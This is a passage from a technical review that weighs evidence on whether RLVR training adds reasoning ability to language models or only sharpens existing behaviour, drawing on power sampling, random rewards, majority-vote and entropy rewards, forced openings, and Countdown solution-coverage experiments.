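If a procedure that uses no correct answers raises a model's score as much as RLVR does, the model probably had the ability already. This conclusion applies only to the model and test in the experiment. Even there, RLVR may have produced its gain in a different way, and some of its gains elsewhere may come from abilities the model did not already have.

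It also depends on the procedure getting no information about correctness from outside the model. An experimenter who picks a setting because it scored best on the test provides some. Agreement among a model's own answers is also evidence about correctness, but it comes from the model.

### Sampling from a sharper distribution

If training only sharpens the base model's distribution, it should be possible to write down a sharper distribution and sample from it with no training at all. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tried this with the power distribution,

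π(y) = p(y)^α / Σ p(y′)^α

where p(y) is the base model's probability for the complete response y, the sum runs over all possible responses, and α is greater than 1. At α = 4, a response that was twice as probable as another becomes 16 times as probable.

Lowering the temperature to 1/4 also raises probabilities to the fourth power, but it does so one token at a time, which gives a different result. Suppose a model starts a solution with method A 40% of the time and method B 60% of the time. After A it always continues the same way, and after B it is equally likely to continue in any of three ways.

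| Response | Base model | Temperature 1/4 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then its only continuation | 40% | 16% | 84% |
| B, then each of three continuations | 20% | 28% | 5% |

The low temperature favours B because B is the more probable first step, while the power distribution favours A because the complete response through A is twice as probable as any single response through B. Favouring A helps if the model tends to concentrate probability on one continuation when its method is sound, but hurts if the high-probability continuation after A is a mistake. If all three continuations after B lead to the same correct answer, a majority vote would find it, but the power distribution would cut that answer's share from 60% to 16%.

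The power distribution is also the optimum of the KL-penalised objective when the reward for each response is the logarithm of its probability under the base model and β = 1/(α − 1). This reward favours responses that are already likely under the base model, whether or not they are correct.

Nobody can compute the sum over all possible responses, but comparing the probabilities of two given responses is easy. Karan and Du therefore use the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard Markov chain method that needs only such comparisons.

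1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 1/4.
2. The algorithm picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The new version replaces the old one with probability min( 1 , [p(new)/p(old)]^α × q(old | new)/q(new | old) ), where q(new | old) is the chance of proposing the new version when starting from the old one.
4. After ten such attempts the model adds another block, and the process repeats until the response ends.

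If the model wrote its revisions at the normal temperature instead, a more probable revision would always replace the old version, and a revision half as probable would replace it one time in eight. No step checks whether the answer is right.

Because of all this rewriting, the method generates about 10 × T/(4 × 192) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling for a response of T tokens. That is 8.84 times as many at 679 tokens, the average length in Karan and Du's tests, and it would be about 130 times as many for a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens.

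The comparison is between the method and GRPO training on MATH, which is also one of the three tests. The other two are HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and GPQA, which has 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. The figures are the percentages of problems answered correctly with one response each.

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
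| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Base | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| | Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| | GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Base | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| | Low temperature | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| | Power sampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| | GRPO | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | Base | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| | Low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
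| | Power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| | GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovers about 87% of GRPO's gain for the two Qwen models. A low temperature alone recovers 67% for one and 54% for the other, so more than half of GRPO's gain there came from sampling less randomly. The widest margin in the table, 60 points on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, is partly due to GRPO making that model worse at programming than it was before training. Karan and Du chose α = 4 partly because it scored best on MATH-500, but accuracy was fairly stable for all values above 2, so this choice can't explain much of the result.

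They also report pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500. GRPO's curve flattens as k grows. Power sampling scores higher than GRPO for every k greater than 1, and higher than the base model until the two meet at large k. If that holds generally, a model can get most of the gain in single-attempt accuracy without losing coverage. But the comparison gives each method the same number of attempts, and one attempt with power sampling takes about as much compute as nine ordinary ones.

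The method did much worse in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base, with eight runs of each sampling method. On 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, it scored 13.75% against 9.58% for standard sampling, a difference of ten correct responses out of 240, but greedy decoding did about as well at 13.33%. The share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. The method is prone to repetition because it favors highly probable text, and repeated text is easy to predict. The test also used longer blocks of 512 tokens with the same ten attempts per block, so the algorithm may have stopped further from its target distribution. A variant that uses less compute by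 revising the text only at selected positions solved 29 of the 120 problems at least once in 16 attempts, while ordinary sampling solved 36.

Other researchers have mainly tried to make the method faster. *Power-SMC* (2026) samples from the same distribution 7 to 40 times faster and matches or beats the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, save computation by revising only where the model is uncertain. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, recover much of the gain with even less computation by fixing the first two tokens of each response.

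### Random changes to the weights

*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) replaces the learning algorithm with random changes to the model's parameters. Its method, RandOpt, makes 5,000 copies of a model and adds a little random noise to every parameter of each copy. It tests the copies on 200 training questions with known answers and keeps the best 50. These 50 copies each answer a new question, and RandOpt chooses the final answer by majority vote.

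RandOpt uses correct answers but gets very little information from them. Choosing 50 copies out of 5,000 takes about 400 bits, as much as 50 characters of plain text, and the noise itself contains no mathematics. If this is enough to match reinforcement learning, a better model must lie very close to the pretrained one.

With equal training computation, RandOpt matched or beat PPO and GRPO in most tests on models of up to 8 billion parameters. But in the main comparison, RandOpt took a vote among the answers of 50 noisy copies of the model, while the models trained with PPO and GRPO answered each question once. When Gan and Isola also took a vote over 50 responses from the PPO and GRPO models, those models scored about 79% on Countdown, a number puzzle, and the differences between methods shrank as training went on. A single noisy copy did much worse than the group of 50 but still beat the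 base model.

Part of the gain came from formatting rather than reasoning. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K, 19.0 points came from questions the base model had answered correctly but in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had answered incorrectly. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting. The 12.3 points don't show new abilities either, since a vote can correct the answer to a question that the base model usually gets right but happened to get wrong.

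Model size matters a great deal. On GSM8K, every random change to the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model made it less accurate, while 64% of changes to the 32-billion-parameter model left it at least as accurate. RandOpt failed on the very small GPT-2 and on models without pretraining. Its gains level off with more copies, and Gan and Isola leave open how far it can go beyond the base model's abilities. Good copies can also be hard to identify. In Lžičař's *Auditing Neural Thickets with Low-Rank Routes*, choosing copies by their score on the test itself gave stronger results than any selection a user could make beforehand.

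### Rewarding agreement

A model's own answers can also be used to reward it. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a model directly on the test questions, without the correct answers. It samples 64 responses to a question, takes the most common answer as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to each response that matches it. It then trains the model on 32 of those responses with GRPO, and recomputes the label as the model changes. The table shows accuracy before and after training, in per cent.

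| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B (distilled) | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 |

The effect on a single question depends on which answer is most common at the start. Suppose the model gives the correct answer 50% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time. The correct answer usually wins the vote, gains probability, and wins the next vote more easily. If the shares are reversed, the wrong answer wins about 96% of votes taken over 64 responses. Each correct response then gets an advantage of about −1, so training makes the right answer rarer and the mistake harder to undo. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*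 (2026) describes this cycle, in which a popular wrong answer is rewarded and its share of the vote grows each round.

A made-up test of 100 questions shows how training a model toward its most common answers affects its scores. On 60 of the questions, the model is right 40% of the time and the correct answer is its most common one. On the other 40, it is right 20% of the time and a wrong answer is more common. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, pass@1 rises from 32% to 60%, the same as the accuracy of a majority vote before training. Pass@16 falls from 99% to 60%, because the model now gives the same wrong answer on every attempt at those 40 questions.

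This suggests that rewarding agreement works on moderately difficult questions and fails on hard ones. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise notes that on complex tasks the majority may share a systematic mistake. Chance can also decide the vote when the majority is weak, so *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a label only when agreement is strong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (November 2026) noted that the field still had no formal account of when majority-vote labels are reliable.

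Zuo and colleagues' trained models scored higher than a majority vote of the initial model, which the made-up test does not predict. On AMC, the accuracy of the majority vote also rose during training. The questions must have affected each other, so that practice on some changed the most common answer on others. The gains also carried over to tests that the model had not trained on. Rewarding agreement can thus improve a model somewhat beyond its initial majority vote, without outside information about which answers are right.

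### Rewarding confidence

Entropy minimisation drops the vote and makes the model more certain. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning* (Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tests three versions. The first fine-tunes the model on its own unlabelled responses to lower the entropy at each token. The second is reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward. The third lowers entropy as the model writes, without changing its parameters. Agarwal and colleagues report that, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the second version did as well as or better than GRPO trained on 60,000 labelled examples.

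Greater certainty helps when the model's first choice is usually right and random slips spoil long solutions. If a solution takes 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake in 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it does so in 90%. But if the model's first choice at some step is wrong, greater certainty makes it repeat that mistake more often.

These results don't depend entirely on test questions leaking into the pretraining data. *One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* describes a 7-billion-parameter model pretrained from scratch on data cleared of test questions. About ten training steps on a single unlabelled example improved its mathematics, logic and coding.

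More surprisingly, raising entropy can help too. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Tianle Wang examines an earlier finding that training with an entropy term and no reward for correct answers raised Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's MATH-500 score by about 25 points. If raising and lowering entropy both produce large gains, the starting score was probably far below what the model could do. A gain on this family of models is therefore weak evidence for any particular theory of what training does.

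### Random and wrong rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Rulin Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps, changing only the reward rule between runs. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | The reference answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The most common of 64 answers from the untrained model | 27.1 |
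| Wrong answers | A wrong answer that had won such a vote | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside a box | 13.8 |

Rewarding answers at random produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct ones. The probability of a reward hardly mattered, as long as it was above zero. On AIME 2024, random rewards, rewards for wrong answers and rewards for formatting each added about 10 points, while rewards for correct answers added 15.3.

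Wrong-answer and format rewards also improved the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, but random and wrong-answer rewards almost never helped Llama or OLMo2 models and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models and found that it worked on Qwen models but often failed on others. This conflicts with the gains Zuo and colleagues report for Llama. The set-ups clearly differed, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct began at 48.6% on MATH-500 in one study and 36.8% in the other.

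### Why Qwen models improve anyway

One explanation for the gain is that training reinforces a habit the model learned in pretraining. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its MATH-500 responses, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Responses with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for those without. Training with random rewards raised the share of responses with code to about 95%.

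Shao and colleagues tested whether the habit of writing Python caused the gain. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training, while the same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%. When they rewarded only responses without Python, the format reward stopped working, but the reward for wrong answers still worked, so code can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy with and without code had stayed constant, the rise in responses with code from 65% to 95% would have added only about 10 of the 21 points. Shao and colleagues suggest that less repetition may account for some of the rest.

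Shao and colleagues use clipping to explain why random rewards strengthen a habit. Without clipping, each token should get as many pushes up as down, because GRPO's advantages average zero when rewards are random. With ε = 0.2, clipping stops pushes up once a token reaches 1.2 times its old probability, and pushes down once it falls to 0.8 times. A token with probability 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08, so clipping only ever stops pushes down, at 0.72. A token with probability 0.1 can reach both limits, at 0.12 and 0.08. Likely tokens therefore gain on balance, which strengthens the habits that consist of them. When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, random rewards brought no reliable gain, although some runs improved and others got worse by chance.

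In a February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues make clipping their main explanation and warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect real improvements in capability. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipped training with random rewards mostly changes entropy. Gan and Isola suggest that even a random direction of training may be good enough if most small random changes to a large model do no harm and many help.

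Contamination may also play a part. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes such results to test questions in the pretraining data, in which case training would mainly help the model recall answers. Tu and colleagues' partial-question test supports this explanation, since it suggested that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen many MATH-500 problems. The explanation also fits Shao and colleagues' finding that rewards for something other than correct answers changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, which was written after the models' training data ended.

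*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that switch the model from reasoning to recall. But it counts a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. That rule would also include questions the model got right by luck or because it wrote code more often.

Recall of exact answers is unlikely to explain everything. Shao and colleagues note that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stays accurate when someone changes the numbers in familiar problems, which it could not do by recalling memorised answers. But it stops writing code when the problem has a new story, so it may have memorised a way of handling certain kinds of question.

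### Which prompts the random rewards act on

Clay and colleagues found that the training questions also matter. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B random rewards on 100 mathematics questions and reproduced the gains. When they used 10,000 general chat prompts instead, the model's MATH score barely improved and its AMC score fell. Their explanation is that random rewards on a narrow set of questions make the model give its usual responses to them more often, which helps if those responses are mostly right.

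The same treatment badly damaged a fine-tuned OLMo 3 model. After 400 steps of random rewards on 100 mathematics questions, its GSM8K score had dropped from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction-following fell by only two or three points. Clay and colleagues see this as the same sharpening with a worse starting point, but sharpening that moves each question towards its most common answer can't explain the whole drop. A model that is right in 86% of its responses must be right more than half the time on at least 72% of the questions, so this kind of sharpening would leave its score at 72% or higher. Training probably strengthened some other tendency that made its answers worse. The two sets of prompts given to Qwen also differ in subject, size and breadth, so the experiment does not show which of these made the difference.

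### Gains that needed correct rewards

For OLMo2-7B, only correct rewards produced a substantial gain. They also had a clear advantage for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on AIME 2025, and they still improved that model when Shao and colleagues withheld rewards from responses containing Python. With correct rewards, the model at first wrote more code, as it did with random rewards. It later wrote less as its accuracy in ordinary language improved, which Shao and colleagues take as a sign that the model was learning something real. Different rewards can therefore lead to equal scores through different changes in the model.

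Even when a gain depends on rewarding correct answers, it may come from an ability the model already had. A fine-tuned version of OLMo2-7B wrote code in 98% of its responses. It was right in 21% of those responses, compared with 40% of the few it wrote in ordinary language. Rewarding correct answers moved it away from code. The model could already reason in words, but random rewards provided no information about which approach worked better.

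## Where in a solution does training change the model?

Training can raise a model's score by changing which approach it starts with, or by changing how well it carries an approach out. If c is the opening of a response to question x and y is everything after it, the probability of the whole response is

P(c, y | x) = P(c | x) × P(y | x, c)

and training can act on either factor.

Suppose a model starts 20% of its responses with a method that works 80% of the time, and the rest with a method that works 25% of the time. Its accuracy is 36%. If training makes it start with the better method 90% of the time, accuracy rises to about 74%. Accuracy would rise by about the same amount if the model chose each method as often as before but the weaker one now worked 73% of the time. Pass@1 can't distinguish these two cases, but an experimenter can by writing the opening for the untrained model and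 letting it continue. If it then does as well as the trained model, training mainly changed how responses start, which is a clear case of sharpening.

### Fixing the first two tokens

Wang and colleagues, whose fixed openings were discussed earlier as an alternative to power sampling that takes less compute, ran this test on the base models Olmo-3-7B and Qwen3-14B. Neither had been instruction-tuned. But Olmo had already seen many long worked solutions, because its developers, the Allen Institute for AI, had followed general pretraining with a "mid-training" stage whose data included machine-written reasoning traces.

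For Olmo, the opening is a full stop and a blank line, which together form one token, followed by "Okay". For Qwen, it is "Alright" followed by a comma. The search that found these openings did not use correct answers.

1. The search ranks possible openings by how probable the model finds them, averaged over 100 MATH training problems, and keeps the top 20.
2. For each opening, the model writes 16 responses to each of 30 training problems.
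3. The search measures how much the 16 final answers disagree, using entropy in bits. An even split between two answers gives 1 bit.
4. It picks the opening with the lowest average.

For Olmo, the chosen opening lowered the average entropy from 1.46 bits to 0.44. As a check, Wang and colleagues scored 500 openings against the correct answers on MATH-500. The chosen opening ranked eighth, 1.1 points behind the best. But agreement is an imperfect guide to correctness. Starting a new line with "Problem" also lowered the entropy, to 0.80 bits, but only 6.3% of these responses were right.

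The table shows pass@1 in per cent, calculated from 32 responses per problem. The reinforcement-trained Olmo model is the version its developers released. Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen model themselves with GRPO on MATH.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B: base | With opening | After RL | Qwen3-14B: base | With opening | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42 | 78 | 75 | 72 | 87 | 87 |
| GSM8K | 45 | 86 | 61 | 84 | 95 | 95 |
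| AMC23 | 31 | 60 | 66 | 46 | 72 | 71 |
| AIME 2024 | 12 | 23 | 35 | 10 | 30 | 27 |
| AIME 2025 | 12 | 23 | 30 | 8 | 21 | 22 |
| OlympiadBench | 25 | 37 | 42 | 34 | 51 | 50 |
| HumanEval (code) | 50 | 70 | 69 | 86 | 83 | 89 |

For Qwen, an opening of two tokens recovers essentially the whole gain in mathematics. For Olmo, it recovers essentially the whole gain on the easier tests, but only about half on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025. The trained Olmo also has wider coverage on those two tests. Its pass@16 is 69% on AIME 2024 and 57% on AIME 2025, compared with 57% and 44% for the base model with the opening. These gaps are uncertain because each test has only 30 problems, but the trained model scores higher on both.

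Olmo's low starting score is partly due to the prompt, which ends without a full stop. Most responses begin by adding one, followed by a new line or a blank line. After a single new line, the model often wrote "Answer" and answered immediately (right 14% of the time), or wrote "Problem" (right 1% of the time). After a blank line, it nearly always wrote "Okay" and worked through the question. So the base model often didn't attempt the kind of solution it was capable of. The openings still helped with a better prompt that included four worked examples, raising Olmo from 39% to 68% on MATH-500 and Qwen from 52% to 83%.

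### Training makes the same openings more common

Reinforcement learning also raised the probability of these openings, from 0.14 to 0.65 for Olmo's and from 0.04 to 0.58 for Qwen's. Wang and colleagues also gave the base and trained models the same preceding text and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each token. The divergence was largest at the first two positions and small after that.

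However, averaging by position can hide changes later in the response. The first token is always at position one, but a later choice of method might come at token 300 in one response and token 900 in another. If the models differed on only one choice per response, by 2 nats (the unit of entropy with natural logarithms), and these choices were spread evenly over 1,000 positions, the average difference at each position would be only 0.002 nats.

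A swap experiment on MATH-500 avoids this problem because it measures accuracy directly. One Olmo model writes the response up to two tokens past the first blank line, and the other continues from there.

| Who writes the opening | Who continues | Pass@1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 41.7 |
| Base | Trained | 43.7 |
| Trained | Trained | 75.1 |
| Trained | Base | 77.7 |

In the last two rows, which matter most, the base model continues the trained model's opening at least as well as the trained model does. The second row is harder to interpret, because if the base model's opening already gives a wrong answer, the trained model has little room to improve the solution. The swap also covers only MATH-500, not the AIME problems where the trained Olmo has its clearest lead.

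If training mostly teaches the opening, it should achieve little when the opening is already there. Wang and colleagues ran GRPO for 300 steps on the MATH training problems, once normally and once with the opening forced at the start of every rollout. Before any training, forcing the opening made Olmo about as accurate as 100 steps of ordinary GRPO did, and Qwen3-14B about as accurate as 50 steps did. Training these two models with the forced opening then added little, while the ordinary runs caught up. The smaller Qwen3-4B gained more from combining the two, reaching in 100 steps the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 300.

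They also edited a single weight matrix in the last layer to make the opening about 95% likely. This brought both main models close to the accuracy they had when the opening was supplied, without any reinforcement learning.

The trained models also depend on the prompt, which supports the same interpretation. A reinforcement-trained Olmo-3-32B scored 90% on MATH-500 with the prompt used in its training, but only 54% with a differently worded prompt. Supplying the opening of the solution under the second prompt raised the score to 92%. The model had evidently learned to start solutions well after one prompt, and this did not fully carry over to the other.

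### Is the opening just a way to get longer answers?

Several controls provide evidence against the explanation that the gain came from more computation alone, although the opening did lengthen Olmo's average response from about 4,800 tokens to 6,700.

- Some other openings led to responses about twice as long as those after "Okay", yet scored below the base model with no opening at all.
- Ten random openings all made responses longer, but none scored above 47%.
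- When Wang and colleagues cut every response off at the same length, the chosen opening was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens upwards.
- Without the opening, Olmo needed a majority vote over nine responses, and 6.7 times as many tokens, to match a single response with it.

The timing of the word also matters, because by the third paragraph the response has usually taken a direction that one word cannot reverse. In the same test on MATH-500, the model scored 38% without "Okay", about 70% with it inserted at the start of the first or second paragraph, and 23–30% with it inserted at the start of any paragraph from the third to the sixth.

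### Turning "chicken" into a reasoning cue

"Okay" contains no mathematics, so its effect must come from what usually follows it in the training data. In Olmo's mid-training data, the word opens 83% of the machine-written reasoning traces. To test for a causal link, Wang and colleagues started from the end of general pretraining and repeated part of mid-training on 10 billion tokens, with every "okay" changed to "chicken".

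| Training data | No opening (%) | "Okay" opening (%) | "Chicken" opening (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 13.8 | 31.9 | 2.4 |
| "Okay" changed to "chicken" | 23.3 | 38.3 | 37.2 |
| Same change, and "Question:" changed to "Okay," in short question-and-answer texts | 26.7 | 0.2 | 40.1 |

With the original data, a response that began with "Chicken" tended to stray from the problem, in one case to an invented one about chicken nuggets. After the change, the model wrote "Chicken, so I need to factor the expression" and solved the given problem. It still used the word for the bird in ordinary sentences. With the full 100 billion tokens of mid-training, the "chicken" opening scored 77% on MATH-500, slightly above "okay" at 75%.

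"Okay" still worked after it disappeared from the mid-training data, probably because the model had learned its effect earlier. But the model almost never wrote it unprompted anymore. Its probability after the blank line had fallen from 0.15 to about 5 in 10 million. A model can therefore have an effective way to start a solution that it almost never uses, and sampling from the model would then miss an ability that a single word brings out.

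### What this implies for much longer training

Once nearly every response starts well, any further improvement has to come from what the model writes after the opening. The forced-opening runs improved little, but they lasted only 300 steps and used one collection of problems, with at most 4,096 tokens per response. They help explain the fast early gains when reinforcement learning starts from a base model, but they do not show what thousands of further steps would do. The released Olmo's lead on AIME suggests that some training changes more than the opening.

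The result also depends on the model. None of the openings that Wang and colleagues tried helped Llama-3.1-8B much. With four worked examples in the prompt, it scored 19% on MATH-500, and every opening lowered that score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained only two or three points, because it already wrote full solutions without help. The trained models in their study all started reinforcement learning from a base model, so the finding may not extend to models that are fine-tuned first.

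### A puzzle with a complete list of solutions

Nobody can list every correct solution to an ordinary mathematics problem, so it is hard to tell which ones a model has stopped using. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using the number puzzle Countdown, in which the model must combine three or four given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. With 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, two solutions are 4 × 7 + 5 − 9 and 4 × 9 − 5 − 7. A program finds every solution, counting trivial rearrangements as the same one.

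Zhou and Li group solutions by their first number and first operation. Both solutions above belong to the group "4 ×". They call the probability of starting in a given group "access" and the probability of finishing correctly from there "execution". The probability of solving a puzzle through that group is the product of the two.

They studied two training runs. One was their own PPO run on Qwen2.5-3B, which had only been pretrained. For the other, they used public checkpoints from GRPO training of the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The last column of the table gives "solution coverage", the average share of a puzzle's distinct solutions that the model found in 320 attempts. All figures are percentages.

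| Run | Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Solution coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0.1 | 22.8 | 9.7 |
| PPO | 50 | 5.1 | 59.6 | 33.7 |
| PPO | 150 | 32.3 | 45.7 | 15.2 |
| PPO | 275 | 28.5 | 38.5 | 11.1 |
| GRPO | 25 | 12.1 | 75.0 | 46.7 |
| GRPO | 450 | 42.9 | 62.1 | 26.8 |

Zhou and Li's headline figure is a 67% fall in solution coverage under PPO, from 33.7% to 11.1%. They measure it from step 50 because fewer than 3% of the base model's responses had a valid format. The final model found slightly more solutions than the base model and solved more puzzles in 256 attempts. The study therefore shows a loss of coverage relative to an early checkpoint that had learned the format, but not relative to the base model. (The text also reports a more than fiftyfold rise in pass@1 between steps 50 and 275, but the table's figures give a less than sixfold rise.) In the GRPO run, 90%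 of responses were already valid at step 25, so the 43% fall there is easier to trust.

The narrowing affected puzzles that the model could still solve. On the 58 puzzles solved at both step 50 and step 275 of the PPO run, solution coverage fell from 56% to 29%.

On another 33 puzzles, the final model no longer succeeded at all, even with 2,048 attempts at each, and it solved none that the step-50 model had missed. But it never gave a readable answer to any of those 33, so it may have failed more because it didn't finish than because it couldn't find a solution. Zhou and Li later took failed attempts on 32 of these puzzles and had the model continue from the point where it would try again. With no hint, 12% of the continuations reached a correct solution, and 23% did when the model was given a workable first move.

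### Most of the loss comes before the first operation

Zhou and Li had their solver write out valid solutions and measured how probable each token was under an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, the log-probability of tokens before the first operator fell by an average of 4.50 nats per token, making each about 90 times less probable. For tokens after the operator, the average drop was 0.28 nats, or a factor of about 1.3. In the GRPO run, the drops were 8.08 and 0.71 nats.

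A solution has many more tokens after the first operator than before it, so the contrast is smaller for whole solutions. Under PPO, the opening lost 8.5 nats in total, about three quarters of the drop, and the rest lost 3.1. That is a ratio of under three to one, compared with sixteen to one per token. Some of the opening's drop may also reflect the solver's wording. The biggest change came three tokens before the operator, at a token to which the early checkpoint already gave only about one chance in 5,400. Zhou and Li attribute this change to the choice of the first number, but the model may just not phrase its attempts the way the solver does.

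Zhou and Li tested this more directly by giving the model a prompt that ended with a first move, such as "Let me try: 4 *", and counting how often it completed a correct solution from there.

| Prompt | PPO, step 50 (%) | PPO, step 275 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No first move | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| First number and operation | 11.3 | 21.2 |
| First calculation completed | 10.2 | 27.6 |

The late model seldom began a solution in one of these groups on its own, but when given a first move from one, it finished correctly about a fifth of the time, nearly twice as often as the early model. In the GRPO run, supplying the first move raised the late model's rate of correct answers from 10.4% to 18.8%. So the model used some starts less often after training but was better at continuing from them.

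The recovery is less impressive than a twelvefold rise suggests. Once the first number and operation are fixed, about 7% of the possible ways to continue reach the target, so 21% is three times the rate of random choice. Many of the puzzles have only three numbers, which leaves little to work out after the first move. On the 82 puzzles with four numbers, the late model succeeded 4.9% of the time, against 1.3% for random choice. The special prompt may also have lowered the starting figure. With that prompt and no first move supplied, the late model found a solution of any kind only 6% of the time, compared with 28.5% with its normal prompt.

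Giving the late model the first move also recovers solutions that training pushed aside much more often than solutions that were always rare. Zhou and Li found 28 groups that the step-50 model had entered at least 5% of the time but the late model never entered in 320 attempts. Given the first move, the late model completed 53% of its attempts in these groups, compared with 8.7% in a larger collection of 276 groups that it never entered.

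### Accuracy and variety change in different places

It would be easy to conclude from this that training mainly changes how the model starts. That is true of the lost variety, but not of the gain in accuracy. For a group of solutions with access a and execution e before training and a′ and e′ after it, Zhou and Li split the change in success as

a′e′ − ae = (a′ − a)(e + e′)/2 + (e′ − e)(a + a′)/2

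where the first term on the right is the part due to access and the second the part due to execution. If access rose from 20% to 60% and execution from 10% to 50%, success would rise by 28 points, with 12 from access and 16 from execution. Over all the PPO puzzles, execution accounted for 65.5% of the change between steps 50 and 275.

In the Olmo experiments on MATH-500, by contrast, the opening of the solution explained nearly all of the gain. The most likely reason is that Olmo could already carry out long solutions because its mid-training had included so many of them, whereas the step-50 Countdown model got only one attempt in twenty right and had a lot to learn about finishing. Better execution does not by itself mean that the model has gained a new ability, since it may only be making fewer mistakes in arithmetic it already knew.

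Training also narrows the first steps of solutions in ordinary mathematics. Zhou and Li compared Qwen2.5-7B with its SimpleRL-Zoo version on six tests. Training raised average pass@1 from 38% to 51% and left pass@64 at about 76%, while the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30%. One GSM8K problem asks how many biscuits a man baked last year, given how many are left now. The base model worked backwards from the final number in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never worked backwards in 64 attempts, and set up an equation in 53 of them.

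When Zhou and Li gave the trained model first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had dropped, it still finished correctly 85% of the time on GSM8K and 71% on MATH-500. A first calculation reveals more of the solution than a first number and operation do, but the model could evidently still use most of the starts it had dropped. Training also does not always narrow the range of first calculations. In the Olmo 3 series, which adds fine-tuning and preference training before reinforcement learning, the entropy of the first calculation stayed close to its fine-tuned level while pass@1 rose from 45% to 61%.

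### Mixing old layers back in

If the late model can still finish neglected solutions, restoring some of its earlier behavior should bring back variety without much loss of accuracy. Zhou and Li tried several repairs on the step-275 PPO model. They chose settings on 50 puzzles and tested on the other 100, with 64 attempts each.

| Repair | Pass@1 (%) | Solution coverage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 11.1 |
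| Ask for a different method | 28.2 | 12.5 |
| Raise the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 | 26.4 | 12.7 |
| Blend layers 20–28 with their step-50 weights | 30.5 | 15.2 |
| Take half the attempts from the step-50 model | 16.1 | 21.1 |

Blending the layers raised solution coverage by a relative 37%. The change in pass@1 could be anything from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 6.5, so accuracy probably did not fall much. Splitting the attempts between the two checkpoints produced even more solutions but lowered accuracy substantially.

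Zhou and Li see the blend's success as a sign that it restores first steps the trained model rarely uses. The gain in coverage fits that explanation but can't establish it, because older weights in nine layers could also add variety later in a solution. The gain does show that much of what training suppressed was still easy to recover from the model.

### Branching points later in a solution

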